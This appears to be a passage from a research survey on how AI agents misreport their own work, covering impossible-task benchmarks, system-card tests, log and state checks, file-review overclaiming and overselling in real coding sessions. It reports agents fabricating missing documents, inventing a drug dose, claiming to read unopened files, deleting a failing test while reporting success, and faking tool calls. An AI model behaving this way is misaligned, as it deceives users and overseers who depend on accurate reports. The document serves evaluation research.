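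Even a harder questionnaire would not test whether a model reports its own work accurately. Rating its familiarity with "ultralipid" requires a model to draw on what it learned in training, whereas reporting whether it read a file requires it to draw on a tool result a few lines earlier in the same conversation. A model could rate its familiarity accurately and still misreport whether it read the file.

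An honest answer also has different consequences in the two kinds of test. A model that rates "ultralipid" as unknown has done what the user asked, but a model that reports that a file would not open has to deliver less than the user wanted. Dunlop and colleagues argued that foils reveal faking only when a false claim would help the respondent get something. For a model, a request it cannot fulfil comes closer to that condition than a vocabulary list does.

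### Impossible tasks for agents

Researchers can make an ordinary task impossible by removing something it depends on. They can delete the file that a user asks about, make the search tool return an error, or remove the image from a question about an image. They can also write requirements that contradict each other. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark that does this, ImpossibleBench, which takes existing coding tasks and makes the written instructions conflict with the automatic tests. An agent can then pass the tests only by violating the instructions. These tasks need careful scoring, because an agent's report that "all tests pass" may be true, while a claim that it followed the instructions would be false.

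Guo and colleagues borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on organizations, where it means hiding bad news from one's superiors. They count a case whenever an agent's final report makes its run look more successful than it was. This definition does not require an intention to deceive, so it is close to what this report calls false success, though it also covers some undisclosed substitutions. Each of their 200 tasks, which cover fields such as medicine, economics and law, contains an obstacle. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, which also judged the final responses.

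| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | It answers without reporting the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | It answers without saying so | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is available | It uses the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | It does not report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
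| The document to download does not exist | It does not report the failed download | 61% | 0–83% |

Besides leaving the failure out, agents that could not download a document often wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as though it were the original. This happened in 22 percent of the runs without a download tool and in 45 percent of those with a nonexistent document. In one task, the user asked for a government white paper on a national AI security strategy for 2027, followed by a policy analysis. A user who received both files would have had little reason to suspect that the white paper was made up.

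GPT-5 also wrote substitute documents, but when the requested document did not exist, it always labeled its version as synthetic, so it scored zero on that type of task. It did much worse on other tasks, failing to report the missing download in 73 percent of runs without a download tool and answering without reporting the failure in 63 percent of runs with a broken reading tool.

Unclear error messages are unlikely to explain every case. In one logged run, the agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and its own output read "Dose found: None." It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When a document merely lacks the answer, the agent gets no error and must judge for itself that the information is absent, which may be why the average was highest for this type.

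The form of the request had a large effect. Many of the instructions for the first two types required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models that had misreported most:

- DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus went from 88 percent to 48 percent.
- Kimi K2 went from 95 percent to 73 percent.
- GLM-4.5 went from 88 percent to 53 percent.

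A good part of the original rate therefore came from prompts that left no obvious place to admit failure. Even so, about half or more of the answers omitted the failure when agents could write what they liked. Removing the follow-up task after a download also reduced non-reporting by 3 to 20 points, but agents fabricated files at least as often. Removing hints about the document's contents made little difference.

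Two remedies reduced the problem but did not solve it. Explicit instructions not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual, lowered the three models' rates from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. The version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a test of a special tool for reporting failure. With this tool, the share of unreported failures fell from 93 to 25 percent when the file reader was broken, but only from 98 to 88 percent when agents had no download tool. Perhaps an agent with a second task to complete treats the failed download as a detail rather than a failure of the whole job.

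### Reports after a visible failure

In a full agent run, a false report may follow a long chain of decisions. The agent might have retried the tool, switched sources or lost track of an early error. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed those complications in *Failure-Transparent Agents* by giving models a user's request and a record of a tool call that had already failed, so that the models only had to write the reply.

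Their 100 tasks cover five kinds of failure: unavailable web pages, missing attachments, crashed programs, denied permissions and outdated data. The prompts also come in five kinds. Some are neutral, while others stress urgency, suggest the expected answer, force a choice between options or press the model to conceal the failure. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators scored the 3,600 replies. They counted a reply as a false success if it claimed, without support, that an unavailable action, check or task had succeeded.

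With ordinary instructions to be accurate and helpful, 22.8 percent of the replies were false successes, but the rate varied widely between types of prompt. For the three models Zhu and colleagues tested first (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), it was 85.0 percent for forced-choice prompts and close to zero for prompts that were neutral, stressed urgency or suggested an answer.

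The average rate of false successes depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The three models wrote 600 replies under ordinary instructions, 120 for each kind of prompt, and 171 of them were false successes. Forced-choice prompts produced 102 of these, and nearly all of the other 69 must have come from the prompts that pressed for concealment. A benchmark with twice as many neutral prompts would have produced a much lower average from the same models.

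These two kinds of prompt also make the results harder to interpret. A model that hides a failure because the user wanted it hidden is being too compliant, which is a different fault from exaggerating its own success unprompted. When the prompt forced a choice, the scoring rules treated an unsupported selection as a violation, although the model may have had no honest answer that fit the user's format. The results are good evidence that some requests lead models to give unsupported answers, but weaker evidence of a general preference for reporting success. The near-zero rates on neutral prompts are evidence against such a preference, at least when the failure is plainly visible to the model.

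Strict formats partly explain why Guo and colleagues found so much more misreporting, but not the cases that remained after they lifted the format requirement. Their agents also had to carry out several steps, so the error was one message among many, and they counted a failure to mention the obstacle as misreporting even when the agent didn't explicitly claim success. Their models were also older. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

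Zhu and colleagues compared the ordinary instructions with two alternatives. One told models not to claim any access, check or result that the evidence did not support, and to state the limitation. The other, which they call an evidence contract, required a reply with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| False successes | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
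|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The contract reduced the overall rate by 21.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 16.2 to 28.0. Asking for transparency worked well for some models but barely for Nemotron, while the contract worked for all six. The share of replies that annotators judged useful also rose from 75 to 99 percent, so the models were not just refusing to help. The contract may have worked because it gave the admission its own place in the reply, but the wording and the format changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The four fields could also have revealed to the annotators which instructions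 a model had received.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. Every one of their tasks had failed, so they cannot tell whether models that followed the contract would also have reported failure, or hedged needlessly, after a tool had worked. Phillips and Clancy's survey had the same limitation when it asked only about things that did not exist.

### Missing-input tests in system cards

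AI developers run similar tests before releasing models and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's behavior and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports three tests that use impossible tasks. In the first, OpenAI removes all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. In the second, the model must answer questions that require web browsing, but the browsing tool returns errors. In the third, the agent gets coding tasks with an obstacle it cannot overcome. For each test, OpenAI measures the share of responses that misrepresent the model's actions or reasoning.

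| Share of deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The training covered the same three situations as the tests: impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content. The improvement shows that developers can train this behavior, but it is less clear how far the behavior extends to unfamiliar obstacles. In the tasks that Guo and colleagues built, GPT-5 often hid the failures of a broken file reader, which suggests that the behavior does not extend to all of them.

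Paulhus and colleagues caution that the over-claiming score loses its validity if some human respondents know about the foils and others do not. The comparison with o3 also has a similar problem. GPT-5 was trained on impossible tasks of these kinds, so its lower rate need not mean that it is more candid in general.

Later results show that the gain was fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images far more often than GPT-5.1. When the prompt imposed a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 answered 34.3 percent. OpenAI attributes part of this increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format over saying that it had no image. With looser formats, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54 percent, still well above GPT-5.1's 34.1 percent, so the strict format can't be the whole explanation.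 GPT-5.1's rate was almost the same with both kinds of format, so a strict format does not always increase false answers.

Violation rates also depend on how a violation is defined. In the same update, GPT-5.2's rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6 to 25.6 percent. Some of those tasks described a different codebase from the one the model had been given, and the model tried to write the entire described codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt rather than falsely claiming success without trying. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also reports switching to a stricter definition of deception for an impossible coding task after the system card was published. Rates from different years may therefore reflect changes in scoring as well as in models. OpenAI was still running the tests from the GPT-5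 card when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, these are cases where the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the content of missing inputs. The test uses two sets of 500 prompts, one for each situation. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview answered honestly in 84.8 percent of cases when the tool was unavailable and in 93.8 percent when an input was missing. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 and 91.8 percent, better on the first set but slightly worse on the second, a decline that a single combined score would have hidden.

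### How to build a good task foil

**The agent must be able to see the failure.** A usable foil leaves clear evidence in the log, such as an error message or an empty result, before the agent writes its report. Otherwise, a misleading tool could be the cause of a false report. The fixed failures that Zhu and colleagues used easily meet this condition. A file that happens not to contain the answer is harder to assess. One possible check is to show the log to a fresh copy of the model and ask only whether the step succeeded. If the copy can't tell, the original agent's false report may reflect poor comprehension.

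**The answer format must let the model admit failure.** A multiple-choice question needs an option such as "cannot be determined," and a form that accepts only an integer needs somewhere to enter an explanation. Strict formats are common in real software, so the 88.8 percent rate for missing images matters to anyone who deploys a model that way, whatever its cause. But it measures how a model resolves a conflict between two instructions, and only a prompt without that conflict can show whether the model leans toward success on its own. A prominent button for reporting failure may prompt the agent to report a failure it would otherwise have left out. Running the same task with and without the button would measure this effect.

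**Each impossible task needs a solvable twin.** The twin should use the same request, tools and format, except that the file opens or the image is there. Suppose an agent attempts 50 impossible tasks and their 50 twins, and completes all of the twins. It reports success on 10 of the impossible tasks and 49 of the twins. Under a new reporting rule, it reports success on only one impossible task, but also on only 35 twins. The false success rate has fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent, but the agent now describes 15 finished jobs as failures. Its sensitivity has fallen from 2.9 to 2.6, and its criterion has risen from −0.6 to about +0.8. The rule made the agent more reluctant to report success without making it any better at recognizing success. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues could have detected such a change, because they used no solvable twins.

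Survey respondents can grow suspicious as they see more foils, which is a good reason to keep foils a minority. Models that start each task in a new conversation cannot grow suspicious this way, so researchers can use as many impossible tasks as solvable ones and estimate the rates for both equally well. This advantage disappears if the model remembers earlier tasks.

**The setup must look ordinary.** A model that recognizes a test might admit failure only in that test. Guo and colleagues' early prompt described the requested white paper as "a simulated file." They replaced that description with a normal filename and a believable request, and removed any wording that pressured the agent or warned it against fabrication.

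Recent models may recognize a foil even when its wording is plausible. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behavior have so far been modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists such evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can establish. Researchers can make foils harder to recognize by copying real requests and error messages, and by breaking tools in the ways they break in normal use. They also need to keep writing new foils, because published ones can end up in the next model's training data.

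## Checking reports against system state and action logs

Most tasks that people give to agents are possible, so researchers have to check whether a claim of success is true. They can compare the claim with the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, or with the agent's action log. These two checks detect different errors.

### What each yardstick catches

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program with missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and told the user that they would now exist. The log shows the edit, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors came back because the agent's code discarded every database command it was supposed to run. Only a check of the final state could expose this. A claim to have read 221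 files, however, can only be checked against the log, because reading a file leaves no change for a state check to find.

| False claim | Does the final state expose it? | Does the log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I issued the refund" | Yes | Yes, because it contains no refund call |
| "My edit fixed the bug" | Yes, if the check covers the bug | Only if the agent ran a test that failed |
| "I read every file" | No | Yes |
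| "I checked this file line by line" | Only if the agent missed a known defect | No, because it shows only that the text reached the agent |

A state check works only if someone has defined the correct end state in advance, which benchmark designers do but ordinary users rarely do. Logs exist for nearly every run, but someone has to match the report's loosely worded sentences to tool calls, and the records may not settle the matter, which is why Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved.

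The log is also independent evidence only if the agent cannot tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which the evaluator METR studied agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### False success in customer service

Advani used the final state to check 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The benchmark's program marked 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted these failures into the three groups mentioned earlier by searching each closing message for phrases that signal completion ("successfully," "has been," "all set") and phrases that signal failure or a handover ("I cannot," "unable to process," "shall I proceed"). A message with only completion phrases counts as a false success, one with only failure phrases counts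 as an honest failure, and the rest are unclear.

| | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The phrase search doesn't compare the message with the log, so it can count a true report as a false success. Suppose an agent breaks the airline's rules by cancelling a booking and then writes "your booking has been cancelled." The statement is true, but the run counts as a false success because it failed and the message contains a completion phrase. Such cases are probably uncommon. A human annotator read 200 of the failed runs in full and confirmed the label for 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. This is reassuring if the annotator compared the claims with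 the tool calls and didn't just judge the tone of the message.

Unlike in the other two domains, the simulated customer in telecom also has some control and can see whether the problem is gone, so it can contradict an agent that wrongly reports a fix. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success but treats it as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it produced only 15 false successes. Telecom failures may also end more often in a transfer to a human, which counts as an honest failure. The overall figure of 36 percent depends heavily on the mix of domains and would be 47 percent without telecom.

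Longer reasoning did not prevent false success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which had the highest false-success rate, wrote an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning in its false successes, compared with 486 for other models. It used much of that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked and did not go back to the database to check.

In AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded "success" for 1,425 of the 1,879 failures with a recorded status, a false success rate of 75.8 percent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all long out of date, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents. The published counts are still useful because they also include how the agents reported their successes, which the tau2-bench data do not.

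The two agent designs that Advani analyzed wrote "fail" 454 times, and all 454 of those runs had failed. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those runs had also failed, so every error favored success. With the usual adjustment for a rate of 100 percent, their criterion is about −1.9, while the accuracy-maximizing criterion for agents that fail three tasks in four is about +0.5. These agents reported as if they passed 99 percent of their tasks. That meets the test for success-signaling bias set out earlier, although overconfidence could have produced the same pattern in agents that never learned their real pass rate.

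### Why AI judges missed false successes

Advani tested five language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

The best score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the closing message. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. A version of the prompt that supplied the task's full specification, including the expected actions, did no better (0.632).

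Advani attributes this to the judges' trust in confident language. Three of the judges scored runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs with failure phrases, regardless of the outcome. This is good evidence that wording affects judges, but it can't be the whole explanation. If confident closings were the main problem, removing them should have largely solved it, but doing so raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521.

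Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges. Advani trained them on counts of words and word pairs, and they reached about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from their training data. Unlike the judges, they had the advantage of learning from thousands of graded runs on the same benchmark which words tend to accompany failure.

An obvious worry is circularity. Phrases in the closing message determine which runs count as false successes, so a classifier that reads the closing message might just be finding those phrases again. Advani checked this in three ways:

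- Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the score only from 0.940 to 0.939 (on a random split of the runs, which is easier than a split by task).
- A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw nothing else.
- In AppWorld, where the labels came from a database field and the classifier saw only the sequence of tool calls, it scored 0.95.

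The first two checks show that the classifier doesn't depend on the labeling phrases, but not that it detects failure. Telecom supplied 44 percent of the true successes but only 2 percent of the false ones, so a program that only recognized telecom conversations would score 0.71. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged at most 0.70, not far above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

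The AppWorld check has a different problem. It compared false successes with honest failures, so every run in it had failed. The classifier therefore learned to predict what the agent would report, not whether the agent had completed the task. For the same reason, the judges' poor AppWorld scores (0.54 at best) are not evidence against them. A perfect judge would have judged every run a failure and scored about 0.5.

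Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier finds 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge finds 13 percent. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs but about 45 percent of the judge's. When 45 percent of runs are false successes, flagging 10 percent of runs can find at most 22 percent of the false successes.

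More recent evidence suggests that judges can do well when their task is better defined. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports from real coding agents, the logs preceding each report, and a list of common errors in such reports. The model had to identify each checkable claim and compare it with the logs. On 419 reports that the researchers had labeled by hand, it scored 93 percent on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80 percent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, so the newer model probably accounts for part of the improvement over Advani's judges. The task is also easier, because deciding whether a log supports a sentence doesn't require knowing what the final state should have been.

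### File reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth and colleagues built their file-review benchmark, OverclaimBench, around the action log. Its tasks are long but possible, and all the tools work. Agents must write a one-page brief and state how they scoped the review.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 |
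| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. This left 1,140 runs. Every collection fit in every proprietary model's context window, so those agents could have read everything.

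A file counts as "touched" if the agent's tool results contain at least one line found only in that file. Seeing the filename alone doesn't count. The rule is deliberately lenient, since an agent that sees one such line gets credit for the whole file. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 percent).

Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files. In 409 runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review. Together with the 213 undisclosed gaps mentioned earlier, this means 80.4 percent of incomplete runs had misleading reports. In the remaining 152 the agent admitted the gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the runs eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91 percent of them, and most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission.

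| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of completeness | Gap left out | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 83% |
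| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 59% |

The ranking depends on whether omissions are counted. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap in its review, while Claude Opus 5 either claimed a complete review or admitted the gap. Omissions seem worth counting here because the prompt asked about the review's scope. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules," which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

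One Claude Sonnet 5 run opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. False claims of completeness were about as common among runs that had read under a tenth of the material as among runs that had read almost everything, which suggests that agents weren't just losing track of a few files.

This doesn't establish that the models knew their reports were misleading, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether they did. But the agents had the evidence in their own context, and some runs used it well. One Claude Opus 5 run reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and identified the 113 unread proofs as the main gap. So the model can keep track of what it has read, though other runs may not have done so. Smyth and colleagues suggest two untested explanations. Training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, or the training tasks may have been so easy that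 models always finished the work they claimed to have finished.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for runs that touched every file. But runs that admitted their gaps missed even more (76.8 percent), partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. A false claim is therefore not a sign of unusually poor work, but it does harm by giving the reader no reason to look again. Detection depended far more on how much the agent had read. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects for which they had seen every relevant line and only 1.8 percent of the others.

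The proof reviews also show a limit of logs. Some agents received a faulty proof, restated the bad step in its correct form, and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. The log confirms only that they received the text, so it could not be used to count these runs as overclaims.

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues had six Claude and GPT models do the reviews again, with or without subagents, additional agents that take on part of the work. Each condition had 600 runs.

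| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Admitted gaps | 66 | 12 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Requiring agents to use subagents led to better reviews and fewer misleading reports overall. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent, because agents almost stopped admitting that reviews were incomplete. The gaps in these reviews may have been smaller and easier to overlook. The agent that writes the final report may also be repeating its subagents' claims without seeing which files they opened. An overclaim in a delegated run is therefore weaker evidence that the reporting agent ignored information it had.

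The 80.4 percent figure comes from only five scenarios and does not describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the results may be biased against that model. They also made the collections large and tangled, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, though by a different and stricter standard. Smyth and colleagues also did not examine how agents described complete reviews. Calculating a criterion would require a count of agents that read everything and reported a gap anyway.

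### Finishing a task without declaring it finished

An agent can also complete a task and never report that it did. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGIL, a benchmark that scores completion and reporting separately. Models control a simulated robot in household scenes, with tasks such as finding a lamp or opening a refrigerator. They see one first-person image per step and aren't told whether an action worked. To end a task, the model must submit a report, usually "success" or "fail," before it runs out of steps.

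One score is the share of 1,000 tasks that the model completed, and the other is the share that it both completed and reported correctly. The last two columns below separate the two kinds of reporting error. Each false success rate is the published count of false "success" reports divided by the number of failed tasks.

| Model | Completed | Completed and correctly reported | False success rate | Completed tasks with no report |
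|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 53% | 1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 59% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 87% | 6% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same number of tasks, but Doubao correctly reported completing about twice as many. InternVL hardly reported anything, and after completing a task it often kept moving around until its steps ran out. A benchmark that counts only false successes would therefore make InternVL look like the most honest model in the table.

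Some models rarely admitted failure. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ended a failed task with a report, it reported "success" in about 225 of 243 cases. This may be partly because a model could keep trying until its steps ran out and never had to choose "fail."

A model that sees only camera images can honestly misjudge what it has done, so a false report here is weaker evidence of bias than one that contradicts a database result. But for the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the robot had made no measurable progress in 65 to 88 percent of false "success" reports, so misjudging a nearly finished task cannot explain most of the errors. The researchers suggest that the model may misread the scene or may use "success" as a standard way to end a task, but they cannot tell which from their data.

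They also tested whether better information about actions would improve the reports. After each action, the model learned whether its path was blocked and whether it was too far from an object. Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of correctly reported completions rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports (including wrong answers about an object's state) fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported completions rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. Knowing that a path is blocked helps a robot move, but the model can't tell from that whether it has reached the goal.

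### Proofs that agents can check themselves

Chen and colleagues withheld any signal that the goal had been reached, because a model that received one could report correctly by repeating it. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave agents something close to that signal. Nine models tried to prove 341 advanced theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The agents could run the checker as often as they liked before reporting "solved" or "unsolved." A separate grader then checked the proof.

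Of the 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 agreed with the grader. The other ten all claimed success on runs the grader had rejected. Most of the reports could have been accurate simply because the agents had solved the theorems, so the false success rate is calculated only over failed runs with a recorded report. The grader rejected 1,369 of the 3,069 runs, and 100 runs have no recorded report. If all 100 were failures, the rate is 10 in 1,269, or 0.79 percent. If none were, it is 10 in 1,369, or 0.73 percent.

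The rates for individual models are less certain. GPT-6 Astra made two false claims in 60 failures, a rate of 3.3 percent (95 percent interval, 0.4 to 11.5 percent). Gemini 3.7 Flash made four in about 160.

All ten errors favored success, which would happen about once in 3,000 times if agents misread failures and successes equally often. The grader's stricter standard alone might explain this. Unlike the agents' own check, the grader also verified that the theorem was unchanged and that the proof used only permitted assumptions. A proof could therefore pass the agent's check and fail the grader's, while the reverse could hardly happen.

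The low rate must be due mostly to something about the setting, not to unusually honest models, because four of the same models also took part in OverclaimBench. Claude Opus 5 admitted all 130 of its failed proofs, but only 25 of its 61 incomplete file reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted 139 of 140 failed proofs, but only 3 of 59 incomplete reviews.

**A yes-or-no question** leaves little room for vague wording, but models can still answer it falsely. AppWorld's agents also had to choose between "success" and "fail," and they reported three quarters of their failures as successes. VIGIL's fixed list of answers did not prevent false reports either. The AppWorld models were much older than current ones, so a fixed choice might help more now.

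A clear standard is not enough to ensure accurate reports either. Agents claimed to have read files they never opened, even though whether an agent has opened a file is as definite as whether a proof is valid.

**The agent's ability to run a checker** is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The agent can use Lean to find out whether its proof works, often moments before it reports. In each of 432 runs for which Arnal and colleagues counted tool calls, the agent compiled its work at least once. A file-review agent also has the relevant evidence, but it is scattered across dozens of tool results, and the agent has no command that combines it. The agents in the proof task may also have expected someone to check their proofs, which would separately discourage false claims.

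A lack of incentive doesn't seem to explain why false reports of success were rare. A report of "solved" ended the run at once, but the software normally rejected a report of "unsolved" if the agent had used less than a tenth of its budget, and replied that the agent had not worked hard enough. This happened in 835 runs. An agent that had learned to claim success whenever that was the easiest way to stop could have done so in these runs. Only 118 of them eventually produced a valid proof, and at most ten of the other 717 ended with a false "solved."

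The existing experiments come close to testing the checker's effect. Arnal and colleagues reran 72 of the problems without a way to run Lean code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successes fell from 43 or 44 to 4, but they give the accuracy of self-reports only for the main runs. If the checker explains the low false success rate, false reports should be much more common among the 68 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol failed without it. Similarly, giving file-review agents a command that lists the files they have not opened should make false claims of completeness much rarer.

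## Misreported success in real use and in developers' own tests

Benchmark designers choose their own tasks, so the rates of misreported success they measure don't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. Recordings of real work are better evidence of that, and an agent doing a real job has no test to recognize. But real jobs rarely come with a verified outcome, so researchers have to judge the agent's report by the transcript or the user's reaction.

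### Overselling in real coding sessions

Transluce, an organization that studies how AI agents behave, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. More than half came from the public collection described in *SWE-chat*, which has about 6,000 sessions by open-source developers. The rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

By Transluce's definition, an agent oversells when a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. The agent might say that something works when it could not check, leave out an error while announcing success, or claim a test that it never ran. This counts as overselling only if an accurate report would have been easy to give. A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit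 issues" does not cover skipped tests. A false claim still counts if the agent corrects it later.

In one session, an agent had to update a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. One test was failing, so the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact. In its summary for the user, it listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark.

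Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts and marked some cases as severe. A severe case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Two of the examples that Transluce wrote for the judge show where the line falls:

- An agent had to interview a user about a product, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a specific choice each time and saved the list as the user's decisions. This was severe.
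- An agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working," although the page required a login and the agent had never seen it. It had written the link itself and the update had gone live, so it had some basis for the claim. This was overselling, but not severe.

| | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

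The headline rate of about 2 percent applies only to SWE-chat. The rate for both collections together is about 1.1 percent. The headline rate is also conservative, because the judge had to answer "not severe" whenever the transcript left room for doubt. A false "tests pass" that wastes a developer's afternoon would probably count toward the 34.7 percent but not the 1.8 percent. However, the 34.7 percent also includes claims as minor as the one about the menu link.

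The rates in the two collections differ sixfold, so neither can be assumed to be typical. The collections involve different users and projects, and probably a different mix of models. A few heavy users can also have a large effect. When Transluce separately counted agents that bypassed reviews or other checks on their work, one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases.

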